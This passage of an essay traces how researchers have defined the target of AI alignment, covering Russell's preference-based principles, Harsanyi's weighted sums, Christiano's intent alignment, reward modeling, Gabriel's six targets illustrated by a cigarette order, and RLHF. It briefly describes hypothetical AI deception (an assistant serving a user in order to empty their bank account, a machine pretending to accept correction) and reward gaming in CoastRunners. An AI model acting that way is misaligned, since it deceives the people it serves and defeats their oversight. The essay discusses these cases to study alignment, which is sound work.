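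His other remarks on morality don't reveal a settled position. He says moral standards change as civilization progresses, "or drifts, if you prefer". He doubts that we can assign probabilities to moral theories as we do to tomorrow's weather, but he wants people to work out which theories avoid unacceptable consequences before they entrust momentous decisions to machines. When he discusses how many people there should be, he suspects philosophers are missing some fundamental axioms. Both a realist and someone who thinks moral principles depend on us could write that.

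The clearest evidence is in another endnote, where Russell says that his approach accommodates the moral theories of different individuals and "doesn't insist that any one of those moral theories is correct". This leaves open the possibility that one of them is correct. If Harriet believes in objective moral truths and wants Robbie to respect them, her belief affects her preferences, and Robbie has to take it into account.

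So the summary is wrong about Russell's motive. His approach does let engineers work without deciding whether moral realism is true, but he said he dropped "values" because the word made people think he wanted to tell them how to live. The analyst at Duck of Minerva, not Russell, brought up moral realism, and wanted machines to pay more attention to objective values.

### Whose preferences count, and for how much

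Using "preferences" instead of "values" means that people don't have to agree on the good life before a robot can cook for them, and nobody has to defend liking pineapple pizza as morally correct. But a machine still needs a rule for choosing when people's preferences conflict, and Russell discussed this problem at length in a later chapter.

Russell first considers a machine that serves only its owner, like the one that delayed the secretary-general's plane in his TED talk. Laws could forbid such tricks, and some people have proposed making owners liable for whatever their robots do, as many American states do with dogs that bite. Russell replies that a loyal robot with a selfish owner would make sure nobody caught it. It would also push into queues and ignore a passer-by having a heart attack to keep its owner's ice cream from melting.

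He prefers to start by treating everyone equally. He draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. Harsanyi also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent acting for a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two people, this means

total = (Alice's weight × Alice's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility).

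The theorem does not fix the weights, but Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make them equal. The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both will welcome a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and the beach if it is sunny, because each expects to get the outing they want. Russell and two colleagues showed that, when beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time towards the people whose expectations turn out to be right. Russell admits that this sounds inegalitarian.

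Scale is also a problem, because Alice's choices show how she ranks things and trades them off, but not how strongly she feels about them compared with Bob. She might rate a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or feel both a thousand times more strongly and rate them at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way, she would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, so the third principle is of little help.

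Russell was less pessimistic about this than many economists. He thought that brain measurements might help, and so might a common measure such as time. For example, we could ask how many extra minutes in an airport lounge each person would accept to avoid a pinprick. He suspected that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. If necessary, we could assume that everyone has the same scale, but that would be a decision to treat people equally, not a discovery about their preferences. Better measurements would create a new problem if they revealed what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a person who feels everything so intensely that giving him everyone else's resources would maximise total utility.

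Some readers objected that the first principle is speciesist because it leaves out animals, and perhaps machines. One anticipated the defence that people naturally pursue their own preferences, and pointed out that humanity's preferences are not any one person's own.

Russell says in the book that people already care about animals to some extent, so a machine that serves people will too. Anyone who wants more is asking people to build machines that care more about animals than people themselves do, which he thinks is hard to justify. He believes much of the harm we do to animals comes from short-sightedness, which machines could help us overcome. If people come to care more about animals, the machines will adapt. He also warns that giving every animal the same weight as a person would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill alone outnumber us by about fifty thousand to one.

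The krill are a good argument against equal weights, but not against giving each krill a very small weight. Russell himself suggests a reason for unequal weights when he says that all humans are utility monsters compared with rats. If so, a rat would count for less because it feels less, not because people don't care about it. Russell lets human indifference to a pig decide how much the pig matters, though he does not let Harriet's indifference to Bob reduce the weight that Robbie gives to Bob's preferences. The phrase "human preferences" makes this difference part of the principle without justifying it.

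### People who want others to suffer

The hardest cases for the principle are people who want others to be worse off. Russell's model of how people care about one another shows why. Call Alice's own well-being *A* and Bob's *B*, and let *c* be how much Alice cares about Bob and *d* how much Bob cares about Alice:

Alice's utility = *A* + *c* × *B*

Bob's utility = *B* + *d* × *A*

If Robbie maximizes the sum, he is maximizing

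(1 + *d*) × *A* + (1 + *c*) × *B*.

Suppose Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, so that *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 0. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 1, so Bob may end up with less because he is nicer. Russell replies that Bob would not object under this model, and that the result seems less strange if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

Now suppose Alice is malicious. If *c* is −0.5 and *d* is 0, her malice halves the weight on Bob's well-being. If *c* is −2, the weight becomes −1, and Robbie should make Bob suffer even if Alice's only gain is the pleasure of knowing about it.

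Harsanyi wanted to leave such preferences out of the sum. He argued that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige him to help that person hurt another. Russell agrees that designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". In the model, this would mean treating a negative *c* as zero, so that Bob's well-being counts fully again.

Sadists may be rare, but Russell thinks envy is common and works in much the same way. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs offered sympathy, the farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

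It is hard to remove envy from the sum because it can hide affection. Suppose Alice cares about Bob, with *c* equal to 0.5, but also resents any advantage he has over her. If her envy, *e*, is 0.5 as well, her utility is

*A* + 0.5*B* − 0.5(*B* − *A*) = 1.5*A*.

The terms in *B* cancel out, so when she has to choose between benefits to herself and benefits to Bob, she acts exactly like someone who doesn't care about him. But if Robbie ignores her envy, her utility becomes *A* + 0.5*B*, whereas a truly indifferent person's remains *A*. Robbie would have to treat the two women differently although their choices are the same, so he would need other evidence, such as what they say, to tell them apart. Russell notes how hard that would be. He also worries that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so he doesn't simply recommend ignoring them.

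These exceptions fit awkwardly with his statement that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be. He could fairly reply that Robbie doesn't tell the sadist what to want and only refuses to help, but someone still has to decide which preferences to exclude.

A retired science fiction writer raised this problem in a LessWrong post, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*. The writer understood why Russell thought "preferences" was the better word but was uneasy about a machine that learned them from behaviour, because someone would still have to specify which preferences are good, as parents do when they teach children. The writer also thought that Russell added so many qualifications that "ultimate" was a poor word for the third principle. This is slightly unfair, because a machine can learn what a sadist wants from his behaviour and still refuse to provide it,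 though the refusal has to come from something other than what it learned about his preferences.

### A right to life as a limit on the weights

In a later exchange, Russell made a moral judgment of this kind. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, had written that AI could not align with human values because people have never agreed on a single conception of the good life. Russell considered this a straw man. In his reply, which Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, he said that nobody he knew in the field believed in one universal set of values to put into a machine. He argued that an AI that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect their differences. A decision that affected only Chinese people would reflect their supposedly communitarian values, and one that affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism. A decision that affected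 both would require trade-offs, whoever made it.

He then considered someone with a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you. He told Gardels that we would say your right to life trumps that belief "every time", and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have.

A simple sum has no such limit. If a million believers would each gain one unit of utility from a killing and the victim would lose 100,000, the killing would raise the total by 900,000. Harsanyi's rule about malice may not help, because the believers need not enjoy the victim's suffering. They may pity him and think that God has left them no choice.

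Russell could defend the limit by its consequences. In *Human Compatible*, he says that a utilitarian would not cut up one person and use the organs to save five others, because life would become unbearably insecure for everyone. The same reasoning would rule out most religious killings, but it depends on how frightened people become, so it might not rule out a secret one. A right that always takes precedence is a stronger rule, and Russell supports it by appealing to what "we'd say".

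Nearly everyone would agree with him about the killing, but the believer would hear a moral judgment, which the word "preferences" was supposed to avoid. That judgment is now in the weights the machine puts on the things it pursues, rather than in the list of those things. Elkus's question about who decides applies to the weights as well.

### How close Russell came to Yudkowsky

Russell knew that his first principle resembled coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, he says that the proposal has "the same general flavor", because a superintelligent system would work out what humans, collectively, really want. He also cites Yudkowsky's warning against programming a few great moral principles into a machine. In another note he regrets that Yudkowsky's term "muddle" never caught on.

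The films serve much the same purpose as Fred's two boxes. In both cases, the machine should give a person what she would choose if she knew more, even when she asks for something else. But Yudkowsky's extrapolation also allowed for changes in people's characters. Russell was more cautious, and distinguished updating a preference from changing it. Harriet updates her preferences when she tastes durian and discovers that she loves it. If a drug or brain surgery makes her love it, her preferences have changed, and it isn't clear whether Robbie should serve the earlier ones or the later ones.

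Russell's machines would serve the current preferences of people now alive, and would adjust as those preferences changed. His example is the ancient Romans, who enjoyed watching gladiators die and built their economy on slavery. Machines with a permanent list of Roman preferences would still be staging the fights. Russell's machines would have stopped the fights once people no longer wanted them, but would not have tried to work out what the Romans might have wanted after centuries of reflection. He also imagines people in 2019 trying to bind those of 2099, and compares this to a constitution that nobody can amend. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to overrule those of 2019 after suitable deliberation, since they will live with the consequences.

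The drawback of this flexibility is that if everyone took Yudkowsky's pill and began to want to kill, the machines' instructions would change, except where the rules against malice or the right to life prevented it. Like Soares, Russell knew that a machine might cause such a change itself, and that forbidding it to influence people would not solve the problem. He suggested that machines learn which ways of changing their preferences people find acceptable. Someone might welcome the changes that came from travelling, from living among people who explore many moral traditions, or from thinking alone for a while, without knowing in advance what they would be.

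This would bring Russell closer to extrapolation. A researcher who once discussed this with him had the impression, perhaps mistakenly, that Russell wanted AI to learn how people would like to deliberate about morality and then carry out that deliberation. On hard questions such as population ethics, the machine would not simply copy people's present opinions. The result could be much like Yudkowsky's for someone who wants to think everything through, but if someone is content with her present views, the machine would have no reason to look beyond them.

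## 2018 to 2021: instructions, intentions, interests and values are told apart

Russell's machine has to learn what each person prefers and then weigh everyone's preferences against one another. Meanwhile, other researchers defined alignment more modestly, which put off most of the hard questions about people's wishes. The best-known definition came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

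### The assistant that buys apples

Christiano calls an AI (A) aligned with its operator (H) if A is trying to do what H wants, even if A is mistaken about what that is. For example, he would call A's behaviour aligned if it went to the shop for apples because it believed H liked them, although H prefers oranges.

Christiano explained this with a distinction from the philosophy of language. He meant the definition to be read *de dicto*, or "about what is said", so A only has to be trying to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. If the definition were read *de re*, or "about the thing", A would have to be trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges, and it would fail because it is trying to buy apples.

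Alignment in this sense concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an order, overlook a side effect, or foresee one without realizing that H would mind it. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Telling it everything about H's tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. It could also misjudge whether to ask H about the fruit, a decision that depends on how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

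The narrow definition lets people work on giving machines good motives without first settling what is good for people. Christiano thought the problems he was leaving out were much less urgent and would probably need entirely different techniques. He had previously used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human preferences or values, which included clarifying what those are.

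The definition still contains the phrase "what H wants", which Christiano called even more problematic than "trying". The phrase doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's Fred wants the box he asks for or the box with the diamond in it. Christiano counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem, yet he also wanted to keep alignment separate from "understanding what humans want". Perhaps he meant that designers must specify what kind of thing a want is, so that the machine has something to aim at, but can leave the machine to find out what a particular person wants.

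The word "trying" is also a problem, because engineers can't assume that an AI is trying to achieve the objective they trained it on, just as people who use contraception are not pursuing what natural selection favoured.

Some readers liked that the definition separated motivation from competence, but one of them objected that some urgent problems are problems of competence. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up, or give them arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Another reader asked how to distinguish an AI that is mistaken about someone's wishes from one that is pursuing something else. If a robot infers a woman's goals from her behaviour using a bad theory of human psychology, and ends up with goals unrelated to hers, it is hard to say whether it is still trying to do what she wants.

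One way to tell is to see how the machine responds to correction. If the assistant learns that H prefers oranges and goes back to the shop, it was plausibly trying to please H all along. If it hears the complaint and keeps buying apples, it was aiming to buy apples, or had come to. This test fails if the machine has a reason to pretend, but it gives the *de dicto* reading some content.

Christiano came to call the property "intent alignment", as he did on the podcast AXRP (2021). The intent is the AI's, not the human's. His example on the podcast was an AI that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. He had therefore moved from what one operator wants to what everybody wants, a step that a definition with a single H does not explain.

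### The user's intentions

In November 2018 Leike, Krueger and colleagues, working mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They defined a solution as a policy that produces such behaviour, where a policy is a rule for what the agent does after any history of events.

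The assistant that buys apples is aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Leike and colleagues', because H meant to end up with oranges and the assistant has not behaved as the user intended. A different AI might fetch the right fruit every day only because it hopes to get access to H's bank account and empty it. Christiano would call this AI misaligned because of what it is trying to do, while Leike and colleagues would have to point to what it would do once it had access.

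They wrote about intentions for a practical reason. Games provide a score, but tasks such as answering emails well or running a business do not. The user knows what she wants, and the machine has to learn it from her. Her intentions also distinguish brilliant surprises from useless ones. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned a game of Go in its favour. AlphaGo was still doing what its makers intended, unlike programs that have found equally surprising ways to score by exploiting bugs in their simulators.

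Leike and colleagues proposed having the user give feedback on outcomes, training a second model to predict that feedback, and rewarding the agent according to the model's predictions. This assumes that machines can learn intentions accurately enough. They thought the assumption reasonable because most humans can do it, and because machines had learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from labelled examples. The comparison slightly overstates the case, because people already agree on what to call a dog in a photograph before the machine sees it, but someone who asks for a business plan may have no intention about most of its details until she reads a draft.

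"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) set aside what it called the "preference payload": whose preferences an agent should serve, how to trade off those of different users, and when the agent should disobey. It acknowledged that these questions are important but covered only one agent and one user, and said its method would work with any ethical outlook if people supplied enough feedback. This makes the method widely useful, including to people with bad intentions, because a machine can learn a swindler's intentions as easily as anyone else's.

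### Can the choice of values wait?

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up the questions that his colleagues had set aside. He first asked whether anyone could safely leave them until later. What he calls the "simple thesis" holds that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load whatever values they like afterwards. The Arbital entry on "value" had relied on a similar division between choosing a goal and loading it.

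Gabriel's doubt comes from how reinforcement learning works. An agent that maximizes reward resembles an act utilitarian, who maximizes happiness, so happiness can replace reward fairly easily. Rights are harder to accommodate. If a person has a right not to be tortured, nobody may torture her even to produce a larger total of something good, and an agent built to maximize a total has trouble respecting that limit. Kantian theories require an agent to examine its reasons for acting, which was beyond most AI systems in 2020. The choice of method could therefore favour some moral theories over others before anyone has discussed them.

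He also denied that learning from human behaviour would avoid the choice. Someone has to decide which people the machine learns from, and whether to include sociopaths. The data can show what people do and believe, but not whether they are right.

### Six targets and a packet of cigarettes

Gabriel noticed that people had stated the aim of alignment in different ways. Wiener wrote of the purpose we "really desire", Leike and colleagues wrote of intentions, and the Asilomar principles, from a 2017 conference on AI, referred to "human values". Gabriel distinguished six possible targets, mostly for the case of one person and one AI, and gave reasons for moving from each to the next.

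A request for cigarettes can show how instructions, intentions, interests and values differ. Nadia stopped smoking three weeks ago. On Friday night, after a bad day at work, she tells her shopping assistant to get her cigarettes as fast as it can.

If the assistant follows *instructions*, it does what she tells it to do. Taking "as fast as it can" literally, it pays a courier $80 to bring the nearest packet, a brand she can't stand. Gabriel illustrates excessive literalism with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He also describes a program that researchers trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

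So Gabriel turns to *expressed intentions*, under which the AI does what the person means. Nadia meant her usual brand, at about the usual price, from the shop on the corner, and the assistant orders that for $12. Gabriel thinks researchers are entirely right to put so much effort into closing the gap between instruction and intention. Closing it may require a machine to understand language and also the culture and institutions that let people leave things unsaid.

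But intentions are incomplete. Gabriel takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that an intention is part of a larger plan, which people fill in as they go. If the shop has run out of Nadia's brand, her intention may not cover whether to buy another or go without, and a machine that acts very fast can't always wait for an answer. Intentions can also be irrational, misinformed or harmful, as when the assistant did exactly what Nadia meant and so helped to end three weeks of effort.

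An AI could use *revealed preferences* when it has no instructions, since it can learn them from behaviour. Nadia has given up smoking four times before, and each time she was soon buying two cartons of cigarettes a month. The assistant concludes that she prefers to smoke. It orders two cartons tonight and plans to order two more next month, whether or not she asks.

But her attempts to quit are also behaviour. Her record fits both someone who would rather not smoke but can't resist and someone who enjoys smoking and likes making resolutions. Gabriel points out that this difficulty is general, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. A function that rates every outcome equally, for example, makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among these functions, an observer may have to make a controversial assumption about how rational people are. Behaviour is also poor evidence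 of what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies.

Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences any authority, even if an AI could infer them perfectly. Some people choose things that harm them, and others have learned to want too little. People also have preferences about one another's private behaviour, such as whom their neighbours sleep with. An AI that counted these like any others could restrict the neighbours' freedom to satisfy someone who has no legitimate say in the matter.

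He therefore considers *informed preferences*, what the person would want if she were rational and informed. One packet was enough to end each of Nadia's earlier attempts to quit. If she thought clearly about that, she would not want the assistant to order cigarettes, so it doesn't. Informed preferences are the first of the six targets under which she does not get cigarettes.

But Nadia already knows what smoking does to her, so information won't remove the craving. Gabriel's definition refers to instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to one's ends, but she has two conflicting ends, to smoke tonight and to stop for good. Yudkowsky's extrapolation dealt with such conflicts by asking what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". Gabriel used a similar idea in *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), a Future of Life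 Institute podcast interview about his paper, when he described second-order desires, which are desires about the kind of person one wants to be. A system that recommends videos could offer stimulating rubbish to satisfy a viewer's first-order preferences, or art-house films to satisfy the second-order desire to be highbrow. If it served the viewer's interests, it might suggest cookery lessons, and if it had a moral aim, it might suggest something about factory farming.

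Gabriel objects that designers who relied on informed preferences would have to correct the preferences they observe, and that, as Hume's argument implies, the correction might not remove cruel or self-destructive aims. Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, reply that reason also applies to the choice of aims. They would not call it rational to spend one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of one's health and friendships. Gabriel thinks people agree too little about which aims are rational for this reply to help.

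Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem’s problem*, argue that he was too quick to dismiss this target. They sketch a theory of idealized observers and an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer. If the method works, it would largely answer the complaint about correcting observed preferences. Whether it also answers Hume depends on how they idealize the observer, because an observer who is only rational and informed could still be cruel.

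Gabriel's fifth target is *interest or well-being*. The AI now does what is objectively best for Nadia, so it declines to order the cigarettes and offers her nicotine patches. Gabriel believes that people disagree less about well-being than about rationality, since most accounts of well-being include health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. An assistant that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves, and one that considered everybody's interests would be less likely to harm others. But because well-being includes autonomy, an assistant that constantly overruled Nadia would damage one part of her well-being to protect another.

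Gabriel moves on from interests because serving one person's interests can wrong other people, for example if she would benefit from stealing. Someone must also decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether to count animals and people who are not yet born. The natural environment may also have value in itself, apart from anyone's interests. Gabriel told the Future of Life Institute that devoting an AI to well-being would look almost like utilitarianism "via the backdoor".

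His final target is *values*, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". He favours this target partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For instance, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else, so it gives weight to a person's intentions but also limits them. Moral principles can also take account of rights and fairness when many people's claims are combined, and can cover animals, future generations and the natural world.

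How the assistant responds to Nadia's order now depends on the principle it follows. Since she lives alone, an assistant that follows Mill may order the cigarettes after all. If she shared a bedroom with an asthmatic sister, it might ask her to smoke outside. An assistant that put health before liberty would refuse the order.

Her neighbour Omar makes the same request. He has read the medical evidence, enjoys smoking and has no wish to stop.

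| Target | Nadia, who is trying to quit | Omar, who is content to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nearest packet, at any price | Nearest packet, at any price |
| Expressed intentions | Her usual packet | His usual packet |
| Revealed preferences | Two cartons, repeated monthly | Two cartons, repeated monthly |
| Informed preferences | No cigarettes | His usual packet |
| Interest or well-being | No cigarettes | No cigarettes |
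| Values | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle |

Only an assistant that serves informed preferences is sure to treat the two smokers differently. One that serves interests protects Nadia from her craving but overrules Omar, who has thought about the matter. One that serves values may instead give both of them what they asked for. But if it does so out of respect for people's own decisions, it faces an earlier question again, whether Nadia's decision is tonight's order or the resolution she made three weeks ago. The sixth target is therefore a way of choosing among the other five and limiting them, and it can't be applied until somebody picks the principles.

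### Facts, definitions and beliefs

Gabriel makes three statements about values that are hard to reconcile. He says that values are, roughly, "natural or non-natural facts" about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. A natural fact is one that science can study, such as whether a policy makes people happier, while a non-natural fact would be a moral truth that science can't study. His definition of the alignment target adds that an individual or a society defines what the AI ought to do. He also says that in practice designers can align an AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself.

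The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should hit. Gabriel told the Future of Life Institute that participants in many parts of the world gave more weight to the lives of the affluent. Suppose a society believes that a car should hit a poor pedestrian to spare a rich one. If values are facts, the society may be wrong. If the society defines what the car ought to do, in the sense that its judgment makes an act right, then the car ought to hit the poor pedestrian. A car aligned with the society's beliefs will hit the poor pedestrian whether or not those beliefs are true.

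Gabriel must be using "defined" to mean something closer to "spelled out". People have beliefs about what is good, which may be true or false, and the machine works from them because it has nothing better. He can't mean that an act is right because a society says it is, since he called building this bias into an AI deeply problematic and rejects "naive" cultural relativism in the paper.

On that reading the three statements are consistent, but the target is now what people believe about value, rather than value as Gabriel first described it. The word's meaning has changed between his definition and his argument, where he writes of values as ideals that members of a culture share. Later researchers have complained that his definition is vague. The phrase "the individual or society" also leaves open which of them prevails when Nadia's morality differs from her neighbours'.

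The change matters because moral beliefs can have the same faults as the targets Gabriel rejected. He moved on from intentions because they can be misinformed or unethical, and from revealed preferences because they can reflect entrenched discrimination. The beliefs about rich and poor pedestrians could be misinformed, unethical and shaped by discrimination. By his own method, he ought to have a seventh target, such as true beliefs about value or beliefs that would survive reflection. He comes close when he describes a maximally aligned AI as one that does what it ought to do from "an appropriate evaluative standpoint". But he asks how people with different beliefs could choose principles fairly, instead of looking for a better kind of belief to add to the list.

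### Why the metaethical dispute matters little to him

Gabriel thinks the dispute matters little, partly because a machine would follow people's beliefs about value in either case, which has practical benefits even if there are no moral facts. He also argues that someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else with evidence and argument, because free people who reason well will still disagree about how to live, a claim he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The discoverer would have to impose the theory through a very powerful technology, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. In the interview he added that many people have been sure they had found the moral truth, and have often gone on to do terrible things.

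This is a good reason not to let a small group program its moral theory into everybody's machines, but it rests on the moral premises that people are free and equal and that domination is wrong. A moral realist may regard these premises as facts, while an error theorist can share the aspiration without thinking it true. So Gabriel can leave the metaethical dispute open, but he needs people to accept a particular piece of liberal political morality. Someone who believes that God has settled how everyone should live will not accept it just because it is neutral on metaethics.

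Two online posts question how far researchers can avoid metaethics. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of the nature of values, and that because nobody has one yet, the right position for now is uncertainty. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* considers the question from Christiano's side. It uses "metaethics" in an unusual sense, to mean the problem of deciding on a correct ethical system, and asks who counts as a person, which voting system to use, and what to do when people's answers depend on how the question is worded.

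Gabriel would agree that the questions about persons and voting need answers, but the other post presents a real disagreement. If there are moral facts that an AI could discover, tying it to principles that people already accept has a drawback, because everyone may be wrong. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. But under his proposal, people have to accept a better morality before machines act on it, and a moral realist might not want the victims of a widespread error to wait that long.

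### Choosing principles fairly

Adapting a phrase from Rawls, Gabriel concludes that the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical", and he considers three ways to solve it.

People might already agree on some principles, though for different reasons. Some believe in human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state or think rights promote welfare. Gabriel finds this promising, but it has limits. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but give no guidance on which goals an AI should put first. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. He also cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what these meant. Companies produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa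 and South and Central America were poorly represented.

Another method is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and might want opportunities for humans to control it. They might also insist that AI benefit the world's poorest people before anyone could call it value-aligned. By that standard, an AI could do everything its user intends and still not be value-aligned.

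The last method is to add up people's views. Besides the problems with preferences that he has already described, Gabriel points to results in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individual rankings into one. The oldest of these problems needs only three voters. Suppose they rank three principles for AI as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
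| Ann | Rights | Welfare | Virtue |
| Ben | Welfare | Virtue | Rights |
| Cara | Virtue | Rights | Welfare |

Ann and Cara put rights above welfare, Ann and Ben put welfare above virtue, and Ben and Cara put virtue above rights. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular, so no utility function fits it. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no rule for combining such rankings can satisfy a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel has more hope for discussion and voting on general principles, because people who have endorsed the rules an AI follows have a reason to regard its decisions as legitimate.

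### Page 137, and a shorter list

Gabriel writes near the beginning of his paper that the goal of value alignment is to ensure that powerful AI is properly aligned with human values, and he cites page 137 of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He attributed this aim to Russell again in the podcast interview. But on page 137 Russell is describing a failure, in which we give machines "objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own", as Gabriel and Ghazavi quote him. "Human values" is Gabriel's wording. It is a reasonable guess at what the corresponding success would be, and Russell had himself written about aligning AI with human values for years. By 2019, however, he preferred the word "preferences", because "values" led people to think he wanted to install his own morality in machines.

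Gabriel and Ghazavi represented him more accurately in 2021. They reported three prominent answers among AI researchers to the question of what AI should align with, and gave Russell as a supporter of the third:

- instructions, with as much information about safety as possible included in the order
- the user's true intentions, which Leike and colleagues wanted machines to learn
- human preferences, which a machine might infer from behaviour

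Gabriel and Ghazavi no longer list informed preferences and interests separately. They contrast values with instructions, intentions and preferences, each of which can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. They now describe values as the full range of things that we should promote or engage with. They have dropped the phrase "as defined by the individual or society", so their definition is closer to value as what really is good and less like something an engineer could look up.

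Gabriel and Ghazavi also put more weight on the number of people involved. Most technical work concerned one AI and one operator, but a system that advises on parole also affects prisoners, who don't operate it. Such a system may do just what its operators intended and still treat Black prisoners unfairly because of the records it learned from. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this "social value misalignment". To avoid it, they say, AI systems must embody principles that the people affected widely endorse.

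What many people endorse can still differ from what we should promote. Earlier in the chapter, Gabriel and Ghazavi give the philosophers' sense of "value" alongside a definition that designers of technology use, "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics. The Moral Machine results fit the designers' definition better. Participants gave extra weight to people of high status, and this was a sincere moral opinion, but Gabriel and Ghazavi cite it as a widely endorsed view that is hard to justify.

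## 2017 to 2026: preferences as training data, and the case against them as a target

Engineers had already been collecting human preferences as data for several years when Gabriel and Ghazavi listed them among the possible targets of alignment. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Paul Christiano co-wrote, describes a program that learned tasks from a person's opinions of its attempts. The person watched two short video clips of these attempts, then chose the one she preferred, called them equally good, or said that she couldn't compare them.

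Engineers came to use "preference" in a third sense, to mean a rater's choice between two things a machine had produced. In everyday English a preference can be a liking for window seats, and for Russell it was a ranking of whole future lives.

### From choices to a chatbot

Engineers call the technique reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, they trained the language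 model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The method worked well by its own measure, human preference. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues said they aimed to get the model to follow the user's intention, a phrase they took from Leike and colleagues. But their data consisted of contractors' choices, mostly about prompts that customers had written. They said they had aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", not with human values in any broader sense. Other researchers have been less careful. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

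### What a choice measures

Raters are inconsistent, so the 2017 paper does not assume that they always pick the better clip. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its utility, which here means the total reward the program assigns to it. For two options,

chance of choosing A = exp(*u*(A)) ÷ [exp(*u*(A)) + exp(*u*(B))],

where exp(x) is about 2.718 raised to the power x. If A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0, the chance of choosing A is 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1), or 73%. Utilities of 5 and 4 give the same answer, because only the gap matters:

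| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to give meaning to the gaps between utilities, whereas here the meaning comes from the raters' inconsistency.

Training reverses the calculation, so if 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the reward model learns a gap of about 1. The same count could arise because everyone slightly favours A and chooses a little carelessly, or because 73 people firmly favour A and 27 just as firmly favour B. This ambiguity matters in practice because the contractors in the InstructGPT project disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time.

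Even with a single rater, the gap is hard to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula, which multiplies each utility by a number representing how reliably the person picks the better option. A gap of 10 multiplied by 0.1 gives the same 73% chance of picking the better option as a gap of 1 multiplied by 1. So her choices alone can't show whether she cared a lot but chose carelessly, or cared a little but chose carefully.

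Russell's thought experiment also used two films, but each showed a life that the viewer might lead. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor can say which of two lists is more helpful, but her choice reveals almost nothing about which career she would want, or which would suit the customer. Russell would call her choice behaviour, and so only evidence of a preference.

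### The preferentist theses

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the field relies on preferences too heavily at every level. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

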